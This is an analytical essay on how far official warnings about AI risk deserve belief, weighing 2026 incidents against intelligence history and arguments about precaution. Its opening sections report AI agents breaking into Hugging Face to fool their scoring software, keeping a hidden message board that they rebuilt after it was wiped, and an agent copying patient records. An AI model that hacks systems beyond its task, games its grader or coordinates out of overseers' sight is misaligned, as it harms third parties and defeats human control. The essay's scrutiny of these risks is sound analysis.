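Cotra's "50%" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring how close a takeover is. The remaining steps also differ in kind from the earlier ones, because agents would need to share an aim for months and pass it on to their successors while hiding it from the staff. The July group was much less durable. Its activity at Hugging Face fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended, though other agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems. One reader of her essay suggested a simpler explanation,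 that the agents were just trying very hard to finish their tasks.

Cotra's point about concealment is stronger. An agent that wanted power and was good at hiding it would behave well until it was ready, so observers could learn very little from its good behaviour. Today's agents often write out their plans in plain words, so when those plans show no aim of gaining power, that is fairly good evidence that the agents have no such aim. It will be weaker evidence about systems that conceal more.

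Governments would therefore be unwise to wait for an agent that openly tries to seize power. But if they treat even good behaviour as suspicious, no evidence could reassure them, and they could justify any restriction. They could avoid this by deciding in advance which lesser signs would make them act. An agent that hid from its human supervisors, or copied itself to keep running after its task had ended, would be much stronger evidence than anything in the 2026 reports.

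### A harmless task and a serious intrusion

Suppose the Medicare agent, still trying to answer its question about spending, had copied a million patients' records. This would probably be most like an industrial accident. It would not be misuse, because nobody wanted the agent to break in. It would be loss of control only in a limited sense, because OpenAI had failed to direct the agent but could have stopped it at any moment if someone had been watching.

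Slightly different facts would move the case towards misuse or loss of control. If an employee had told the agent to get the figures by any means, the employee would share the blame, and the case would look more like misuse. If OpenAI had ordered the agent to stop and it had carried on, the case would plainly be loss of control. The Hugging Face attack came closer to this than the Medicare breach did, because OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped the agents' message board, before the people responsible understood what it was, and the agents soon built another.

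The distinction makes little difference to the victim, who has to repair the same weakness either way. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that others might deliberately do what his company's agents did by accident. The same incident can therefore be evidence for both dangers. An agent's ability to break in is relevant to both, but its readiness to do so without being asked is relevant mainly to loss of control.

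Politicians often blur the threat from AI systems themselves with the threat from people who use them. Before a hearing with AI companies in October, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, warned of "super-criminal codes" that would hack governments, as though the software were the criminal. In the same sentence, he said they would strengthen cybercriminals and arm Britain's enemies.

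The law may have to be more exact. Australian police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime in the Medicare case and had not opened an investigation. A government review proposed a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their AI models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A court would then have to decide whether the company's precautions were reasonable, without having to find a person who meant to break in. Evidence that standard controls would almost certainly have prevented the harm would count against the company.

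## How reliable such warnings are

When Andy Burnham read from AISI's letter, MPs heard the directors' conclusions but could not examine all the evidence behind them. Blaise Metreweli's audience in Doha had even less information to judge by. Listeners who cannot check all the evidence can still ask how likely the speaker would be to give the same warning if there were no danger.

### How far a warning should move a listener

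Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. Suppose also that officials would warn about 90% of real dangers and 60% of unreal ones, perhaps because officials are rarely fired for being too cautious. Out of 100 such possible dangers, they would warn about nine of the ten that are real and 54 of the 90 that are not. Nine of the 63 warnings would be correct, so hearing one should raise the listener's belief from 10% to about 14%.

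The 60% false-alarm rate matters most. If officials warned about only 10% of unreal dangers, a warning would raise the listener's belief to 50%. If they never missed a real danger but still warned about 60% of unreal ones, a warning would raise the belief only to about 16%.

Silence from officials like these is more informative than a warning. They stay silent in 37 of the 100 cases, and the danger is real in only one of those, so a listener who hears no warning should put the chance of real danger below 3%. British ministers have not warned that AI could let one state conquer another, which is some evidence that they don't expect it. But they also have diplomatic reasons for saying nothing, so their silence is less informative than in the example.

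A second warning from someone with the same habits but separate evidence would raise the belief from 14% to 20%, and it would take six such warnings to pass 50%. If the second speaker only repeats the first, the belief should stay at 14%. These numbers are invented because nobody has counted how often officials warn about dangers that turn out not to exist. They illustrate why it matters where each speaker's evidence comes from.

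### Where the claims come from

Much of what British ministers know about the newest models comes from AISI. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that a minister told the Lords the institute's findings would also inform existing regulators. Warnings from a prime minister, an AI minister and a regulator could therefore all rest on the same few tests.

AISI's published tests are some of the best evidence available, because the institute reports how many attempts a model made and which defences were missing. But few outsiders can repeat the tests before a model's release. A minister said in a June 2026 exchange on Westminster Brief that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In his Munich speech, Kyle also referred to results that Britain would share with its allies but could not discuss publicly.

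Secret intelligence is even harder for outsiders to judge, and a speaker's past access to secrets can make their claims on other subjects seem more authoritative. Lord Browne's RUSI article supporting a ban on superintelligence opens with what he learned as defence secretary about the destruction a nuclear war would cause. That experience makes him worth hearing on catastrophic risk, but it isn't secret evidence about AI.

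AI companies know the most about their own models, but they can choose which findings to publish, and outsiders often cannot verify the results.

Campaigners have supplied arguments and draft laws. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reported that ControlAI drew up Alex Sobel's bill, and Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records Lord Fairfax thanking ControlAI for help with his speech. In the moratorium debate three weeks later, Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee thanked the group for its support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). By July 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers were backing a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat. Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) reported that Baroness Berger leads that campaign through ControlAI.

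Those 125 names show that the concern is widespread in Parliament, which matters politically, but they are not 125 separate assessments of the danger. Fairfax and Foster were right to declare the help they had received, because listeners could then take it into account.

Some warnings rest on an argument that anyone can check. In 2023 Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, told MPs to imagine training a dog with treats. A dog that finds the treat cupboard can help itself without doing what its owner wanted, and Cohen said a superhuman AI system that behaved the same way "could kill everyone", according to The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told*. Three years later, OpenAI's agents did something similar to the dog when they attacked Hugging Face in search of a way to fool their scoring software. Cohen therefore predicted a kind of behaviour that researchers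 have since seen outside the laboratory, but his jump from that behaviour to human extinction has no comparable support.

Readers can also easily mistake who is making a claim, because a department that pays for a report does not necessarily adopt its conclusions. In a 2024 report for the US State Department, the private company Gladstone AI argued that advanced AI was creating new kinds of risk similar to those from weapons of mass destruction. The headline of Claims Journal's article on it, *Government Commissioned Report* (2024), put the government's role first.

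### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm

AI companies can gain from alarm because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one, and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in a listing that could value it at $2 trillion. The former minister Darren Jones wrote that the debate ranged from the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype". Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, said his warning that AI could kill everyone was "not a marketing stunt", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. His resignation makes a wish to sell Anthropic's products a poor explanation for his warning. He may well be reliable about what his former colleagues believe, but they could still be wrong about the danger.

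Alarm also hurts the same companies if it leads to lawsuits, delays or a ban, so their admissions of their own failures are more convincing than their predictions. OpenAI, for example, had little to gain by falsely reporting that its own agents had attacked another company.

Security agencies can use a new threat to justify bigger budgets, and people blame them much more for missing an attack than for expecting one that never comes. AISI also has a reason to word its warnings mildly, because it depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. If its directors exaggerated, they might lose the access that makes the institute useful.

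Ministers want economic growth from AI and also want to look prepared. When Times Radio asked Kanishka Narayan whether he agreed with an expert who lay awake worrying about human extinction, he answered, "I'm incredibly worried about it." Lynch reported that he immediately added that Britain could reduce the risks in the long term only by building the technology itself. Berger also wants serious investment in British AI. Both may be sincere, but their warnings support spending they already favoured.

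None of these motives makes a warning false, but they make officials more likely to warn when there is no danger. In the example above, if officials would warn in 90% of cases whether or not the danger was real, their warning would not be evidence either way, and the listener's estimate should stay at 10%. The estimate should not fall below 10%, so it is also a mistake to treat a company's interest in hype as evidence that AI is safe.

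### Iraq's weapons

The best-known failed British warning is the dossier on Iraq's weapons that Tony Blair's government published in September 2002. It claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and could use some of them within 45 minutes of an order. In the foreword, Blair wrote that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing them. After the 2003 invasion, American-led inspectors searched the country and found no stockpiles.

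Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the intelligence in 2004. He found no evidence that anyone had deliberately distorted it, but he concluded that the dossier had dropped the intelligence committee's warnings about how thin the evidence was. The dossier also did not explain that the 45-minute claim referred to battlefield weapons. Butler thought analysts had overreacted to having underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War.

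An analyst's honest warning can therefore become misleading by the time it reaches the public. The same thing happened on a much smaller scale in November 2026, when Burnham's warning of a tipping point was firmer than the AISI letter it was based on. But No 10 published the letter the same day, so anyone could compare the two, whereas in 2002 the public had only the dossier.

### An attack by 2013 and a cyber Pearl Harbor

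In December 2008 a commission created by the US Congress forecast that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless governments acted decisively. No terrorist group carried out a mass-casualty attack of that kind in those five years. (A sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Syria in August 2013, but Western governments blamed the Syrian state, not terrorists.)

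The failed forecast is weaker evidence against the commission than it seems. Suppose the commission meant a 55% chance of an attack, while a sceptic thought the chance was 1%. Someone who initially gave the two views equal weight should afterwards give the commission's view about 31%, because an event with a 55% chance fails to happen nearly half the time. The commission could also say that its forecast no longer applied, since it was conditional on governments not doing enough and they did spend more on preventing such attacks. Dario Amodei's 2023 forecast about biological weapons has a similar condition. Forecasters who attach one should say in advance what action would count as enough.

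In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", an attack that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. Others had used similar phrases since the early 1990s. America has not suffered such an attack, but hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in 2015. Two years later, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. Panetta was right that cyberattacks would do serious harm, but probably wrong about the form it would take. He gave no deadline, though, so his forecast has not been disproved. A government that had prepared only for a single huge attack would have been poorly prepared for years of theft and ransom demands.

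### The warning about Ukraine

British intelligence correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine. According to a UK government news story, Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, published Vladimir Putin's invasion plan on Twitter the week before Russian forces attacked in February 2022. American and British officials had been warning of an invasion for months, while Russia denied any such plan and several European governments doubted it. People who dismissed the warning because of the intelligence failure over Iraq drew the wrong lesson from that failure.

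The public could check part of the case, because commercial satellites had photographed Russian troops gathering near the border. The claim was also specific, and events soon tested it. But many of the same officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, so they judged Russia's intentions much better than the course of the war.

An intelligence service may be able to steal an invasion plan or discover that a terrorist group is buying laboratory equipment, but no government has a document that shows whether a future AI system will obey its owners. MI5 and MI6 may know things about hostile groups that nobody else does, but their views on self-improving AI probably depend on much the same research and company data as everyone else's.

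### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts have a standard way to express how likely they think something is. Defence Intelligence developed an early version in the 2000s, according to the same news story. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment now oversees analytical standards. The UK government created this post in 2005, the year after Butler reported, according to its *Joint Intelligence Organisation* page.

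The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out seven terms and the approximate range of probabilities each one stands for. Analysts use words because a figure such as 55% would look more precise than their evidence allows. The gaps between the ranges force analysts to choose one term or the other.

Some warnings about AI use terms from the yardstick. According to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*, Narayan quoted the NCSC as saying that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusion more effective. The UK government's 2023 paper *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* used the yardstick throughout.

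| Term | Approximate probability | A claim about AI that used it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI makes parts of cyber intrusion more effective | Eastern Eye |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% | AI malware features in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 | NCSC |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% | Attackers use AI to exploit old flaws at scale across infrastructure by 2028 | Richard Horne, NCSC |
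| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | AI speeds up some related technologies, such as biotechnology, by 2025 | UK government |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% | AI fully automates hacking by 2025 | UK government |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% | Open models overtake the best commercial ones by 2025 | UK government |
| Remote chance | 5% or less | None in these statements | |

The firmest terms appear in fairly modest claims. Officials who warn of catastrophe tend to use words that are not on the yardstick, such as "could", "potentially" and Metreweli's "imminent". Narayan's statement that a breach of Britain's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable" could mean anything from 55% to 100%.

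The terms can also lead readers to relax about an "unlikely" event and prepare for a "realistic possibility", although events with probabilities of 35% and 40% deserve almost the same treatment.

Analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, separately from the probability they estimate. The rating depends on the quality of their information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complicated or changeable the subject is. Someone tossing a fair coin can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst might also put the chance of a coup at 50%, but with low confidence, because one new report could change the estimate completely.

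AISI's directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could" advance faster than people's ability to control them. "Believe" suggests a probability above 50%, and "highly uncertain" resembles a low confidence rating. But "could" means they believe only that the outcome is possible, which is compatible with a 5% or a 70% chance. The yardstick guidance warns analysts against similarly writing that if one thing happened another "might" follow, because this implies a judgement without making it clear.

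The directors were writing a letter, so they did not have to follow these rules for intelligence assessments. But they could have written, for example, that AI was likely to outpace human oversight by the end of 2028, and that they had low confidence in this judgement. Burnham would have learned much more, and the directors would have risked being wrong. If they had no idea whether the chance was 5% or 70%, it would have been better to say so.

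### What the 2023 paper got right

The 2023 paper, which Rishi Sunak's government published before the Bletchley summit, drew partly on intelligence assessments and covered roughly the next 18 months. Its specific forecasts have mostly held up. It forecast that AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025, that open models were highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones, and that terrorists would almost certainly still need physical supplies for sophisticated attacks. The public record contains no clear counterexample to any of these forecasts.

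Its forecast about hacking soon went out of date. In September 2025, a few months after the 18-month forecast period ended, Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign in which Anthropic's own model carried out most of the operation. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulated network attack by itself. Even accurate government forecasts about AI may therefore need replacing every few months.

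Other statements in the paper were much safer. It said threats that nobody had anticipated would "almost certainly" emerge, a prediction that could hardly have failed. The paper's good record on cautious, short-term claims is a reason to trust similar ones, such as the NCSC's forecasts for 2028. It doesn't show that the same government would be good at predicting loss of control or extinction, which the paper did not forecast.

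### The case that officials exaggerate

Critics who accuse officials of threat inflation think the officials make dangers sound greater or more certain than the evidence supports. The argument is strongest where a false alarm would do the public serious harm but have no consequences for the speaker. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called claims that superintelligence was imminent "speculative and technically disputed". It warned that leaders who acted on such claims could divert resources from more gradual problems with AI.

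During the January 2026 debate on AI risk, one peer expressed "some scepticism" about AGI and talked instead about a power cut in Berlin that had nothing to do with AI. It left 45,000 households, four hospitals and 74 care homes without electricity, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Systems*. Money spent on backup power would help in any blackout, but money spent on preventing superintelligence is wasted if it is not coming.

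Experts on a danger may also rate it higher than other informed people do. Built In's *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?* describes a forecasting study in which AI experts put the chance of catastrophe or extinction from AI almost ten times as high as superforecasters did. Superforecasters are people with excellent records at predicting world events. Specialists in nuclear war and pandemics were also more pessimistic about their own subjects. People who fear a danger may be more likely to study it. But superforecasters earned their records on questions whose answers were known fairly soon, which may be poor practice for judging something unprecedented.

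The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case for calm in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think AI may transform society as much as electricity did, but over decades. Laboratories may invent new methods quickly, but companies still have to turn them into products, and hospitals, factories and armies have to reorganise before they can rely on them. Adoption is slow in dangerous work because people demand proof that a system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect society to have time to adapt, and want governments to build resilience instead of restricting access to powerful models. They argue that restriction would concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures would then do more damage.

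The incidents of 2026 support part of this view. Ordinary measures such as monitoring and better isolation would probably have stopped most of them, and people were able to shut the agents down. But slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were still in testing. Criminals also do not wait for proof of safety before using a model. The "normal technology" argument is therefore much stronger for mass unemployment or AI generals than for hacking, where a new model can do harm as soon as someone runs it.

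### Why a small chance may be enough

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international safety report that Kyle cited, accepts that the worst scenarios may never happen. In *National and International Security in an AGI Context* (2024), he argues that governments must still consider how to reduce the risks because of how serious some of those scenarios would be. People buy fire insurance for similar reasons, though most of them will never have a fire.

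The more a safety measure costs, the more likely a disaster has to be for the measure to be worthwhile. Suppose a disaster would cost £2 trillion and a safety measure would cut its probability by a tenth. If the measure costs £1 billion, it pays for itself when the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. At £25 billion the chance would have to exceed 12.5%, and at £100 billion, 50%.

A warning that raises a listener's belief from 10% to 14% should therefore change their mind only about the £25 billion measure. They should support the £1 billion measure and reject the £100 billion one with or without the warning. This is why people who disagree strongly about the danger can often agree on incident reporting or better testing, and why bans need much better evidence.

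The case for precaution is stronger when the harm would be irreversible. A government that delays a useful model by six months can still allow its release later, but nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone or permanently hands control to an AI system. Governments that wait for certainty may therefore wait until it is too late to act, and past false alarms are weak evidence about a disaster that could happen only once.

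Taken too far, this reasoning would justify almost anything, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough loss would outweigh any ordinary drawback of acting. It can also support arguments both for and against a ban. A ban might delay treatments that would save millions of lives, and Lord Markham feared that it would let a hostile state develop superintelligence first. A government needs some reason to think that a particular disaster can happen and that its response would make the disaster less likely. A frightening scenario alone gives no reason to believe either, though tests such as AISI's can provide some evidence that the disaster is possible.

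Governments' actions are also evidence of how much they believe their own warnings. Asked in February 2026 whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control, a minister said that all its risks were under review and that the 2025 edition already listed AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament. After Narayan's speech in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, pointed out that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She told Woollacott that incident reporting, "the most modest measure on the table", was still only under consideration. The Budget later added £500 million for testing and defences, which shows that ministers give the danger some weight. But requiring developers to report serious incidents would cost far less, and a government that fully believed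 its warnings would have little reason to delay it.
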